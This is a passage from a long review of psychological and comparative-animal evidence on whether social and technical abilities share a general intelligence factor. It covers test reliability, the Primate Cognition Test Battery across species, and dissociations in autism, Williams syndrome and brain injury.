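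Wider collections of emotion tests give similar figures. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) found a correlation of 0.19 in 38 samples with 2,988 people. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) combined 471 results from 133 samples and found the same correlation. The link was stronger for tests that presented face, voice and body together. School achievement measures such as SAT scores were unrelated to emotion recognition.

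Tests that ask people to reason about emotions in words tend to correlate more highly with other verbal tests. One such test asks how Eve will most likely feel when an irritating neighbour moves to another state, and the right answer is relief. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.5 between this test and vocabulary.

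There is less evidence on theory of mind itself. Baker and colleagues list results for typical adults on tasks such as Strange Stories and Faux Pas. In Strange Stories, people explain why a character says something that is not literally true, and in Faux Pas, they spot a tactless remark. The correlations with intelligence range from 0.18 to 0.40, but each study tested only 20 to 69 people. With 40 people, an observed correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value between about −0.08 and 0.51.

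### How far the social tests can be trusted

Many social tests are unreliable. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect consistency. Bryan and Mayer found an average reliability of 0.63 for tests of social intelligence, with individual tests ranging from 0.10 to 0.98. The eyes test is not much better. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review in which its reliability ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across 132 studies, with nearly 58% of the estimates below 0.70.

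Chance errors in either test weaken the correlation between them:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)**

If the eyes test has a reliability of 0.60 and the IQ test 0.90, the observed 0.24 implies a true correlation of about 0.33, which is still modest. For the true correlation to be 0.70, the eyes test would need a reliability of about 0.13, lower than in any of the 132 studies. The 0.29 in Bryan and Mayer's table already includes a correction of this kind, so noise is a poor explanation for the gap between 0.29 and 0.74.

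The choice of participants also lowers the figures. In 58 of the 87 studies in the meta-analysis, the participants were mostly college students, who differ less in technical ability than the public does. If the correlation is 0.40 in the whole population and the students' technical scores are only 70% as spread out, the correlation among the students will be about 0.29. But a narrow range of scores also lowers the correlations between technical tests, so it can't easily explain why those are so much higher.

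A more serious problem is that the tests may not measure what their names suggest. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) analysed nine sets of scores on the eyes test, from samples of 558 to 9,267 people. Neither of the two structures suggested by theory fitted any of the nine sets, and the researchers couldn't find a better one, so it is unclear what a high score on the test means.

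Hendel and Brysbaert gave 227 adults four tests of recognising or understanding emotions, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and questionnaires about their social lives. Scores on the emotion tests correlated with one another and with vocabulary and general knowledge. They did not correlate with how well people said they got on with others, how lonely they felt or whether they liked working with people. On one emotion test, which uses short video clips, high scorers were somewhat less confident around other people than low scorers (a correlation of −0.30).

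People may be poor judges of their own social lives. Hendel and Brysbaert mention one study that looked at behaviour instead. In it, police officers who were better at reading emotions in body-camera footage had fewer incidents involving force, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for where and when the officers worked.

Chance errors make social and technical ability look less related than they are, while tests that depend on vocabulary can make them look more related. Few of these tests involve a real conversation, in which a person has to notice something, decide what to do and do it in time. The evidence is good enough to reject both the view that social ability is unrelated to *g* and the view that it is simply *g*. This counts against Wechsler's view, though he could still say that people with equal general intelligence differ in how much they care about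 other people. The evidence doesn't show that people have an innate mechanism for social thinking, because a learned specialised skill would produce the same modest correlations.

### From people to other kinds of mind

A correlation describes a population and depends on what makes its members differ. In a car park, the faster cars tend to have more comfortable seats, because both cost money. This tells us little about a racing car, whose designers put speed ahead of comfort. Among people, illness, poor nutrition or bad schooling can harm many abilities at once, which would make technical and social scores correlate even if the two abilities shared no processes.

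*Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* summarises a study by Isaksson and colleagues of 311 pairs of twins, some of whom had autism or other developmental conditions. Across the whole group, people with lower IQs did worse on the eyes test. The link was weaker when the researchers compared each twin with their own sibling, so shared genes and upbringing may explain part of the correlation. An AI system has neither, and its developers decide how much mathematics and how much conversation go into its training.

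The tasks themselves also contribute to the correlation. Any mind has to keep track of who saw what to work out where Sally will look for her marble, and a long proof also requires keeping track of many facts at once. If overlaps like this explain most of the human correlation, we should expect some connection between technical and social skill in machines as well. But we can't tell from the correlation how much of it comes from the tasks and how much from the way people grow up.

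Low correlations are just as easy to misread. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs explains almost none of the differences in how fast people run, but nobody can run without lungs. Similarly, everyone in these studies may have had enough general intelligence for ordinary social life, and differed mainly in practice, interest or sensitivity to faces. The correlation would then be low even if social skill depended completely on general intelligence. So the correlation of 0.29 is not evidence that a machine could understand people without being able to reason well in general.

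Researchers have also reported general factors in mice and language models, but the same statistical pattern can have different causes. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in language models' scores seems largely to reflect model size, a design setting with no comparable equivalent in people.

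## What comparisons between species show

Comparing species is another way to test whether general intelligence is a single scale, because one species may be far ahead of another in social skill but equal to it in everything else.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. The children, from a medium-sized German city, had been talking for about a year but were several years away from reading and formal schooling. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

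The tests form the Primate Cognition Test Battery. In most of them an experimenter sits behind a table, hides a reward and lets the child or ape point to where it is. Ten tasks concern the physical world and six concern the social world, in six groups:

- Space: keeping track of a reward while the experimenter moves, swaps or rotates the cups.
- Quantities: choosing the larger of two amounts, sometimes after the experimenter has added to one of them.
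- Causality: finding a reward from the rattle of a shaken cup or the bump under a cloth, and choosing or using tools.
- Social learning: copying someone's solution, such as how to get a reward out of a tube.
- Communication: following a look or a pointing finger to the right cup, and gesturing in a way the experimenter can see.
- Theory of mind: looking where someone else looks, and working out which cup a person is trying and failing to open.

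None of the tasks is a false-belief test, so "theory of mind" here means something much simpler than understanding that someone else can hold a false belief.

These are the average percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
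| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The chimpanzees did better on some physical tasks, scoring 70% to the children's 57% at following a reward while the cups changed places, and 74% to 23% at using a stick to pull in something out of reach. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the overall pattern rules out the idea that humans simply have better memory, learning or perception than apes, because those advantages should have helped on both kinds of task. The results fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that small children's main advantage over apes is in learning from others and working with them.

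The totals depend on how much each task counts, though. Social learning is one task with three trials, yet it makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causality also depends on one task, the stick, which each child or ape tried only once. Without the stick, the children lead on causality by about 80% to 63%, and on all physical tasks by about 5 points. A lead of 20 points on social tasks and about 5 on physical tasks is still evidence of a special human strength in social tasks, but the contrast is much weaker than in the published totals.

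Guessing also makes the species look more alike on the physical tasks. It could succeed on 90% of those tasks but only a third of the social ones. When food is hidden under one of two cups, an animal that knows the right cup on 20% of trials and guesses on the rest will be right 60% of the time. One that knows on 70% of trials will be right 85% of the time. The 50-point difference in knowledge therefore shrinks to 25 points in the scores.

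Herrmann and colleagues suggest another interpretation. The children beat both kinds of ape on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, so humans may be special in having a general ability to understand hidden causes, whether the cause is food rattling in a cup or the intention behind a reach. Social and physical understanding would then be more closely related, as in the example of the quiet colleague and the faulty pump. Herrmann and colleagues think this ability may still have evolved first for understanding other people and then spread to physical problems.

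### Human testers and human upbringing

In a 2008 letter to *Science*, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, the primatologist Frans de Waal and his colleagues objected to the comparison because the experimenters were human. The apes had to read the signals of another species, while the children read those of their own. The tester's species matters less when the task is finding food under a cup that has moved. Using human testers could therefore lower the apes' social scores and leave their physical scores almost unchanged, which is the pattern in the results.

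Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no evidence that it mattered whether the apes dealt with a human or another ape. They had also measured how readily each child or ape approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and shyness did not correlate with social scores in any of the three species.

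The evidence on shyness addresses only part of the objection, because an ape can be relaxed around a human tester and still misread the tester's gestures. The tester's role also seems to matter. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) cites a study in which chimpanzees were better at using a human's cues to find food when the human was competing with them for it than when the human was helping. Apes may understand what a reaching hand means but not expect a stranger to help them by pointing out food.

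Upbringing is another difference. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued in 2007 that captive apes and Western middle-class children may not be typical of their species. Tomasello and Call (2008) replied that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more. They also knew of no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic cognitive skills at such an early age.

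Some of the gap between apes and children may come from experience if human-raised apes have more skills. *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence* (Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman, 2019) describes a study that compared chimpanzees with different upbringings. Those raised at language research centres, in close contact with human culture, did better on the battery's social tasks than those raised by their mothers or in a nursery. The latter two groups did about equally well.

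This fits Heyes's view that social skills are specialised but learned. It may also show only that these apes had more practice with humans, who gave the tests. The apes in the original study had grown up in close contact with humans too, so lack of contact is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But nobody has raised a chimpanzee exactly as a German toddler is raised, and the experiment can't separate what humans inherit from what they learn in their first two and a half years.

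### Monkeys, ravens and parrots

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons did about as well as apes on quantities, communication and social learning. Apes are usually ranked well above monkeys, so they would be expected to score higher on the battery. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on space and better than both kinds of monkey on causality, but the difference on causality arose only because no monkey managed to use the stick.

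The theory-of-mind results are the oddest. The macaques scored higher than chimpanzees and orangutans. They followed the experimenter's gaze on 57% of trials, compared with 22% for the chimpanzees and 45% for the children in the earlier study. The baboons picked the cup that a person was trying to reach 82% of the time, close to the children's 85%.

Few people would conclude that macaques understand minds better than two-year-old humans do. Schmitt and colleagues explain that an animal can solve most of these tasks without thinking about minds. Looking up when someone else looks up may be a reflex, and in the reaching task the animal can find the right cup by choosing the one nearest the person's hand. The baboons had also taken part in similar experiments before.

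Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the results do not support a simple link between larger brains and higher intelligence. The results appear to fit a late, rapid growth of social intelligence in the human line after it split from the other apes, but many of the tasks come from research on child development and may be too easy or too hard to separate apes from monkeys. If so, the two groups could get similar scores even if their abilities differ.

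Results from birds make it even harder to rank species. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which pecked at the cups instead of pointing. They tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, although one stopped taking part during the second round. The ravens scored similarly to chimpanzees and orangutans except on the spatial tasks, where the ravens did worse. They already did about as well at 4 months as at 16 months.

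The ancestors of birds and mammals separated roughly 300 million years ago, and ravens lack the layered cortex of a mammal's brain. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that ravens and apes think in similar ways. The study tested only eight ravens, so it could also have missed moderate differences between them and the apes.

Testing whether ravens have a general factor requires checking whether the same individuals do well on both physical and social tasks. Pika and colleagues take the ravens' similar results on the two kinds of task as a sign of general intelligence, but a class can average 60% in both mathematics and French even if the pupils who are good at one are bad at the other.

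Four species of parrot, also reputed to be intelligent, scored no better than chance in any group of tasks on a version of the same battery. Pika and colleagues suspect the testers were part of the reason. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them, while the parrots' fourteen testers had not raised them and included four strangers. It may also matter whether an animal interacts with a human or with its own species. In an earlier study, ravens began to follow the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks old but did not follow a human's until seven weeks later. A researcher who tested ten-week-old ravens only with a human would therefore miss a skill they already used with each other, which supports de Waal's objection.

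### Dogs

Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. As with agents A and B, which species ranks higher depends on how much social skill counts.

Dogs probably owe their social skills to being bred to live with people. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which dogs had better social skills than wolves, their closest wild relatives. They also mention that foxes bred by researchers to get on with people showed a similar advantage. Those foxes became fearful later in life than wild foxes do. An animal that is not afraid of people has more chance to watch and learn from them, so breeding for a calmer temperament might improve social skill without improving general reasoning.

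However, dogs' advantage could be quite narrow. A dog could follow a pointing finger to a cup without any idea what the person believes. The tests also use human signals, and thousands of years of selection have favoured dogs that notice them. A test of how well an animal forms alliances with chimpanzees would presumably favour chimpanzees.

Studies comparing individual dogs have found evidence of both general and specialised abilities. According to Kaufman and colleagues, a 2016 study by Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams found a general factor in dogs. In 2017, Evan MacLean and colleagues used tests modelled on the primate battery and found several distinct abilities. The two findings are compatible, because human test scores also show a general factor alongside narrower abilities.

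### Whether the same individuals do well at both

Average scores show how species differ, but not whether a chimpanzee that is good with quantities also tends to be good with gestures. Herrmann, Hernandez-Lloreda and colleagues (2010) examined this in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities*, using 15 of the tasks and the same chimpanzees and children. Both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. Physical and social tasks shared a single factor in the chimpanzees but had separate factors in the children.

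Taken at face value, this means that social ability is more separate from physical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. It would support the theory that humans evolved a specialised social ability on top of skills they share with other apes. Chimpanzees would also fit the single-scale view better than humans do.

The 2007 study contains a similar hint. It measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, and found that in all three species, individuals with better control did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. If every ability depended on general processes of attention and control, one would expect better control to help with both.

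Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 106 chimpanzees and found that the 2010 result was not robust. Most of the statistical models they tried did not converge on a solution. The original two-factor model did, but most tasks were only weakly related to its factors.

They also analysed scores from another 86 chimpanzees, all from a research centre in Atlanta. A general factor alone fitted these scores poorly. Models that added several narrower abilities, including one for social communication, fitted much better. The model with separate spatial, physical and social factors, which the 2010 study had found only in children, also fitted these chimpanzees fairly well. A separate social ability may therefore not be unique to humans.

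The main problem is that the tasks measure individual apes unreliably. When the 86 chimpanzees took the tests again after an average of 2.4 years, the median correlation between a task's first and second scores was only 0.24. On one of the causality tasks it was slightly negative. The correlation for the overall score was higher, at 0.50. The median for the parts of an IQ test for two-and-a-half-year-old children is 0.78, although the children retook it after only three weeks.

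By the formula for the effect of chance errors, two tasks that each have a reliability of 0.24 will correlate at only about 0.24 even if they measure exactly the same ability. If the true correlation is 0.50, the observed one will be about 0.12. With 106 animals, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly 0.19 either way, which could easily hide the difference between these cases. Some of the change over 2.4 years was probably real, so the reliability on a single day may be higher. Still, these data are too noisy to say with much confidence how chimpanzees' social and physical abilities are related.

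### General factors within species

Researchers have looked for general factors in many other animals. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys from South America. In one task, the experimenter put food behind the same barrier five times in a row, then put it behind another while the monkey watched. A monkey that reached for the first barrier again had failed to drop its habit.

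All 11 tasks loaded positively on a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54. The factor accounted for 6% to 29% of the variation in each task, which is low by human standards. The social tracking task had one of the lowest loadings, but Banerjee and colleagues doubted that it measured a cognitive ability.

The factor correctly predicted which of two tamarins would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had fitted the factor to the same scores it was predicting, so even a meaningless factor would be right more than half the time. They therefore ran the same calculation on 10,000 sets of random scores, and only about 2% of these gave a higher success rate than the real data.

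Banerjee and colleagues do not think a general factor counts against specialised mechanisms. If brains differ in some basic property of their cells or connections, that could make many specialised abilities better or worse together, just as a weak electricity supply dims the lamps and slows the kettle in a house, although each works in its own way. A tamarin or a person could therefore have both a general factor and a separate mechanism for understanding others.

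Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence on general intelligence in animals in 2017. According to a summary by Schubiger and colleagues, evidence for a general factor within species is growing for mammals, mainly rodents and dogs, but is still mixed for primates. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since reported evidence for one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They point out that researchers can alter an animal's brain to find out what causes a general factor, which they can't do with people.

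Animals' scores on different tasks may correlate positively for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. A hungry, calm animal that is used to people will pay more attention and do better on every task than one that is full, frightened or bored. In one experiment, marmosets did worse on a very easy memory task after several sessions of harder versions, probably because they had lost interest. People taking IQ tests also vary in motivation, but an experimenter can at least ask them to try hard.

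Some evidence also supports a ranking of whole species. A 2006 meta-analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues compared groups of related primate species on many kinds of task. Its general factor correctly predicted which of two groups would do better in 85% of comparisons. According to Schubiger and colleagues, such scores rise with brain size, with great apes near the top and lemurs near the bottom. This is probably the best evidence that something like the ladder exists among primates. But Herrmann and colleagues noted that the only meta-analysis of this kind available in 2007 included no humans and no social tasks. Without social tasks, a ranking can't show whether social intelligence rises along with other abilities.

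### Adding a social task

Most test batteries for birds and rodents also leave out social ability. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, added one social task to a battery for wild Western Australian magpies, which live in groups. An earlier study of four physical tasks in these birds found a single component that accounted for 65% of the variation.

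The new battery had three physical tasks. The magpies learned which of two shades of a colour marked cheese, remembered over several days which of eight holes held cheese, and chose between different numbers of cheese strands. In the social task, a bird watched a person hide cheese in one of eight holes, then searched for it.

For the 36 birds that completed all the tasks, the main component accounted for 41% of the variation. The physical tasks loaded on it at 0.63 to 0.79, but the social task loaded at only 0.29 and instead formed most of a second component. Body weight, foraging and how quickly the birds approached the tests did not predict their scores, so differences in hunger or boldness are unlikely to explain them.

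The result resembles the human one, in which people-centred tests are only loosely connected to the others, but it is weak evidence. None of the correlations between pairs of tasks was statistically significant. Four unrelated tasks would produce components that account for 25% of the variation on average, and the largest would be higher by chance. The only social task tested memory for where a person had put something. A bird could do well on it without understanding anything about the person. Blackburn and colleagues accept that they can't be sure the social part of the task set it apart.

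*Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* (2024) reports on 119 free-ranging Japanese macaques, not all of which did every task. Monkeys with well-connected grooming partners were better at holding back an impulse, but no better at the other tasks, which included spatial memory, judging quantities and two tests of responding to human cues. If success in a group depended on one general ability, these monkeys should have done better on most of the tasks. But grooming partners are a rough measure of social skill, since rank and family also affect who grooms whom.

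Researchers still often combine social and physical scores. In 2025, *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* compared chimpanzees' brain structure with their average score on nine physical tasks and four social ones. If every task counts equally, physical skill gets more than twice the weight of social skill.

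## People whose social and technical abilities differ

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is weak or impaired while another is intact or strong. The low correlation between social and technical scores doesn't rule out that technical ability depends completely on social ability, as running depends on lungs. But one clear case of a physicist who cannot tell when people are upset would show that a person can do physics without that skill.

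A dissociation in only one direction doesn't show that social and technical ability are separate, however. Suppose both kinds of test draw on one general resource, and the social test requires 7 units of it while the technical test requires 4. Someone with 5 units will pass the technical test and fail the social one, but anyone with enough to pass the social test will also pass the technical one. If a second person passes the social test and fails the technical one, a single resource can't explain both people, and the two abilities must depend on at least partly different things. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

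A double dissociation, in which some people are impaired in one ability but not a second and others show the reverse, doesn't rule out processes that both abilities share. It also doesn't show that either ability is innate, since a stroke can take away only reading, which is learned. And if researchers give noisy tests to enough people, a few will show each pattern by chance.

### Three scientists with Asperger syndrome

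Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from lasting difficulties with social communication, together with repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests. Asperger syndrome was a diagnosis for people who fitted this description but had learned language and other cognitive skills without delay. In 1999, Baron-Cohen and his colleagues reported on three exceptionally able people with this diagnosis. One was a mathematics professor who had won the Fields Medal, often described as mathematics' Nobel Prize. The others were university students, one of physics and one of computer science. Farrar reported in *Times Higher Education* that at the age of ten the physicist could recite pi to 37 decimal places.

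All three did poorly on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. They had no trouble telling men from women in the same photographs, so poor eyesight or not looking at the faces can't explain their scores. They also showed no weakness in executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions) or folk physics (the everyday understanding of how objects behave). In an interview with Morton (*Think Different?*, 2001), Baron-Cohen said the medallist scored significantly below average on photographs that people with no mathematical ability could read easily. He concluded that the problem was specific and did not affect the mind as a whole.

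Comparing the medallist with ordinary people strengthens the evidence from his case. If mathematics and the eyes test used a single resource, and the eyes test simply needed more of it, people who are far worse than he is at mathematics should also be worse at the eyes test. Most of them are better at it. The comparison is imperfect because those people have not had his training in mathematics.

Three cases show that the combination is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers chose people with a diagnosis that requires social difficulty, so it would have been surprising if all three had scored well. Measurement error is unlikely to explain their low scores, even though the eyes test is unreliable. If its reliability is 0.60, someone whose real ability is average will score at least one standard deviation below average about 6% of the time, and the chance of this happening to all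 three of three such people is about one in 5,000.

The doubt about what the eyes test measures is harder to dismiss, because matching words to still photographs of strangers is a small part of social intelligence. The professor could have found the test difficult and still been good at explaining a proof to a student, which requires a sense of what the student does not yet know.

### Whether one ability comes at the expense of the other

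The cases of the three scientists might suggest that technical and social ability trade off. *Studies of Theory of Mind*, by Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, describes how to test this. If the two abilities are independent, researchers should find people with every combination of them. If one system produces both, most people should be good at both or bad at both. If the abilities trade off, most people who are good at one should be bad at the other.

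In one study, 15 boys with Asperger syndrome took a technical test and a social test. They were about 13 on average and had average IQs. The technical test had 20 questions about how things work, which their schools had not taught. The boys got 16.3 right on average, while other schoolchildren aged 12 and 13 got about 10. The social test was a children's version of the eyes test, with 28 photographs. The boys got 12.6 right on average, while 10- to 12-year-olds got between 20 and 21. Guessing would give 7.

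The gap on the eyes test comes partly from how the researchers built the test. They kept only the photographs for which most of the 10- to 12-year-olds had chosen the intended word, then used the same children as the comparison group, which was bound to inflate that group's scores. But the boys also did no better than children aged 6 to 8, whose answers were not used to choose the photographs.

Among the 15 boys, those who did better on the physics questions tended to do worse on the eyes test (correlation −0.63). This looks like a trade-off, but with so few boys the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.17 to −0.86. None of the other children took both tests, so the researchers couldn't check whether the same was true of them. In the wider population, social and technical scores have a low positive correlation, whereas a general trade-off would make it negative.

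Baron-Cohen told Morton that social and technical ability did not necessarily trade off against each other. He suggested that a child who finds people confusing may have more time for machines. That could produce strong technical skill alongside social difficulty even if the two abilities do not compete for resources in the brain. Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) describes another approach to autism that starts from differences in attention and interest instead of a missing ability.

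Some of the evidence people cite for a link between science and autism is about personality and family background. *The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ)* introduced a questionnaire that scores autistic traits from 0 to 50. Farrar reports average scores of 16.4 for the public, 21.5 for Cambridge mathematics students, 24.5 for winners of a mathematics olympiad and 35.8 for adults with Asperger syndrome. The typical mathematician was therefore much closer to the public than to the diagnosed group. The questionnaire also counts close attention to detail as an autistic trait, so a mathematician can score above average without any social difficulty. Another study found that about 12% of the fathers of autistic children were engineers, compared with about 5% of men in general, though Baron-Cohen pointed out that the other 88% of the fathers were not engineers.

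The clearest candidates for the reverse pattern are people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that severely impairs spatial thinking but affects social skills less. Psychologists gave adults with the condition one test of how objects behave and another of how people behave. The adults did worse on the test about objects than people of the same mental age. Together with the autism results, this resembles a double dissociation. But children with Williams syndrome, though friendly and interested in others, also tend to fail false-belief tests, which require working out what someone else believes, so they are good at only some parts of dealing with people.

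### Savant syndrome

In savant syndrome, a person with a developmental disability or brain injury has a skill far above their other abilities, often in music, drawing, mental arithmetic or naming the day of the week for any date. Only some savants are autistic, and most autistic people are not savants. The popular image of the autistic genius comes more from descriptions published in 1944 by the Viennese paediatrician Hans Asperger than from savants. Nautilus traces the profile of the bright but remote "little professor" to those descriptions.

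These skills show how much one ability can differ from a person's others, but many of them are narrow. A year can follow only 14 calendars, because it can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year. Someone who becomes absorbed in dates can learn these patterns without being able to design an experiment or judge whether a result makes sense. The medallist's research is therefore better evidence about technical ability than a savant's skill with dates.

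### Whether autistic people lack a theory of mind

Autism became central to the theory that the brain has a specialised mechanism for thinking about minds. In the 1985 Sally and Anne study, 16 of 20 autistic children failed the false-belief test, while most typical children and most children with Down syndrome passed. The children with Down syndrome had lower IQs than the autistic children, so low general intelligence did not seem to explain the failures. *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness* (1999) describes autism as a biological disorder that selectively impairs theory of mind, and lists it among the evidence for an innate mechanism.

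*Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) disputes that claim on several grounds. Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, and failing them is not specific to autism, since children who are deaf or blind, or who have a language impairment, are also more likely to fail. The tests also depend heavily on language. In one study, vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation in scores, and in some comparisons it predicted scores better than whether a child was autistic. Autistic people with communication difficulties might therefore fail because they misunderstand the question.

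Gernsbacher and Yergeau also found that several well-known results shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. In the original studies using Strange Stories, autistic people scored an average of 1.7 standard deviations lower than non-autistic people, so the typical autistic participant did worse than about 95% of the comparison group. In more than a dozen replications, the average gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to 59%. Across 27 samples, scores on Strange Stories and the eyes test correlated at only 0.09, so the two tests can hardly be measuring the same thing.

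The philosopher Travis LaCroix goes further in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2023), arguing that the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind is false and that the research behind it is pseudoscience. Baron-Cohen and others replied in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?* that autistic people have, on average, some degree of disability in theory of mind, citing many meta-analyses from 40 years of research.

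Saying that autistic people have less of an ability on average is a much weaker claim than saying they lack it. If they score half a standard deviation lower on average and scores follow the bell curve, about 31% of them still score above the non-autistic average. The meta-analyses can support an average difference, but pooling many studies does not remove a flaw they share, such as relying on vocabulary. The objection about language is weaker for the three scientists, who were highly educated and whose diagnosis excluded early language delay.

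Difficulty reading people is different from not caring about them. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, researchers have consistently found difficulties in recognising what others think and feel, but have reached no consistent conclusion about emotional responses to other people's distress. Baron-Cohen told Morton that many autistic people feel very bad when they learn they have hurt someone.

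### Misunderstanding in both directions

Most of these tests ask autistic people to understand non-autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that non-autistic people also have difficulty understanding autistic people, and called this mutual difficulty the "double empathy problem". *The social self* explains that any two people can fail to understand each other, but that it happens more often when their dispositions and experience of the world are very different. On this view, part of what looks like one person's lack of social ability is a mismatch between two people.

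The children's eyes test illustrates Milton's point, because an answer counted as correct only if most of a group of non-autistic children agreed with it. If he is right, a person's social ability depends on who they are dealing with, so it has no single value. An autistic engineer could score badly on a standard test and still work very well in a team of autistic engineers. The same concern applied to apes whose social skills researchers had tested only with humans.

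An early experiment with 72 people seemed to confirm the theory. People passed a story along a chain, each retelling it to the next. All-autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic chains did, and mixed chains lost more. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites, in chains of six, using one fictional and one factual passage. It found no overall difference between the three kinds of chain. For the factual passage, the results were 125 times as likely if the kind of chain made no difference as if it did. For the fictional passage, they were about 8 times as likely if it made no difference, although the autistic chains lost details slightly faster than the non-autistic ones.

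These results count against the idea that autistic people communicate badly, since the autistic chains did about as well as the others overall. They also count against the double empathy account, which predicts the mixed chains would do worst. But retelling a story depends heavily on memory and speech, and a person can do it well without guessing anyone's thoughts.

*Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) tested mind-reading more directly. In the study, 106 adults watched videos of people getting to know each other and guessed what those people were thinking. The researchers compared the guesses with the thoughts the people in the videos had reported. Non-autistic viewers were generally more accurate than autistic viewers, who were no better at reading autistic people than at reading others. Viewers also found autistic people harder to read.

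In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, Yonat Rum and colleagues tested how well people judge others' feelings rather than their thoughts. 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people watched others tell stories about their own lives and rated the storytellers' emotions from moment to moment. The two groups were about equally accurate, whoever was telling the story. Yet the autistic group rated their own empathy considerably lower, which suggests that some autistic people underestimate their empathy. The participants volunteered through a research database and may not represent autistic people who need more support.

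Other experiments studied how people interact. *Interpersonal Adjustment as An Account for Communication Challenges* had 152 people work in pairs to invent a system of signals. Pairs in which one person had many autistic traits and the other had few adjusted to each other less than well-matched pairs did, as the double empathy account predicts. For *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues asked 102 non-autistic adults to rate conversations among autistic and non-autistic men. The raters gave the highest ratings to conversations between two non-autistic men. Those conversations may have been better, or the raters may have just preferred a familiar style.

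There is somewhat better evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people than that autistic people read one another especially well. The theory is hard to test partly because it is loosely stated. *The double empathy problem* (2024) calls it poorly conceptualised and objects that researchers confuse it with many other ideas. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that autism research urgently needs it as an alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream work. Both could be right, since a theory can expose a bias in existing tests before it is precise enough to test well.

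### Brain injuries and brain scans

Brain injuries can also impair one ability and leave another intact, and doctors can sometimes compare the patient's life before and after. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes during an operation to remove a tumour. His IQ remained well above average, but he went into business with a man his family had warned him about, went bankrupt and could not keep a job. The injury seems to have damaged his social judgement but not his general intelligence.

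In later tests, however, when researchers described social situations to EVR, he could suggest sensible responses and predict what would follow from them. He seems to have kept his knowledge of people but lost the ability to act on it, so he is a better example of the gap between understanding others and acting wisely than of a damaged theory of mind. A man known as B.M. is a better example of a damaged theory of mind. He had damage from early in life to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion, and did badly on theory-of-mind tests but showed no impairment of executive function.

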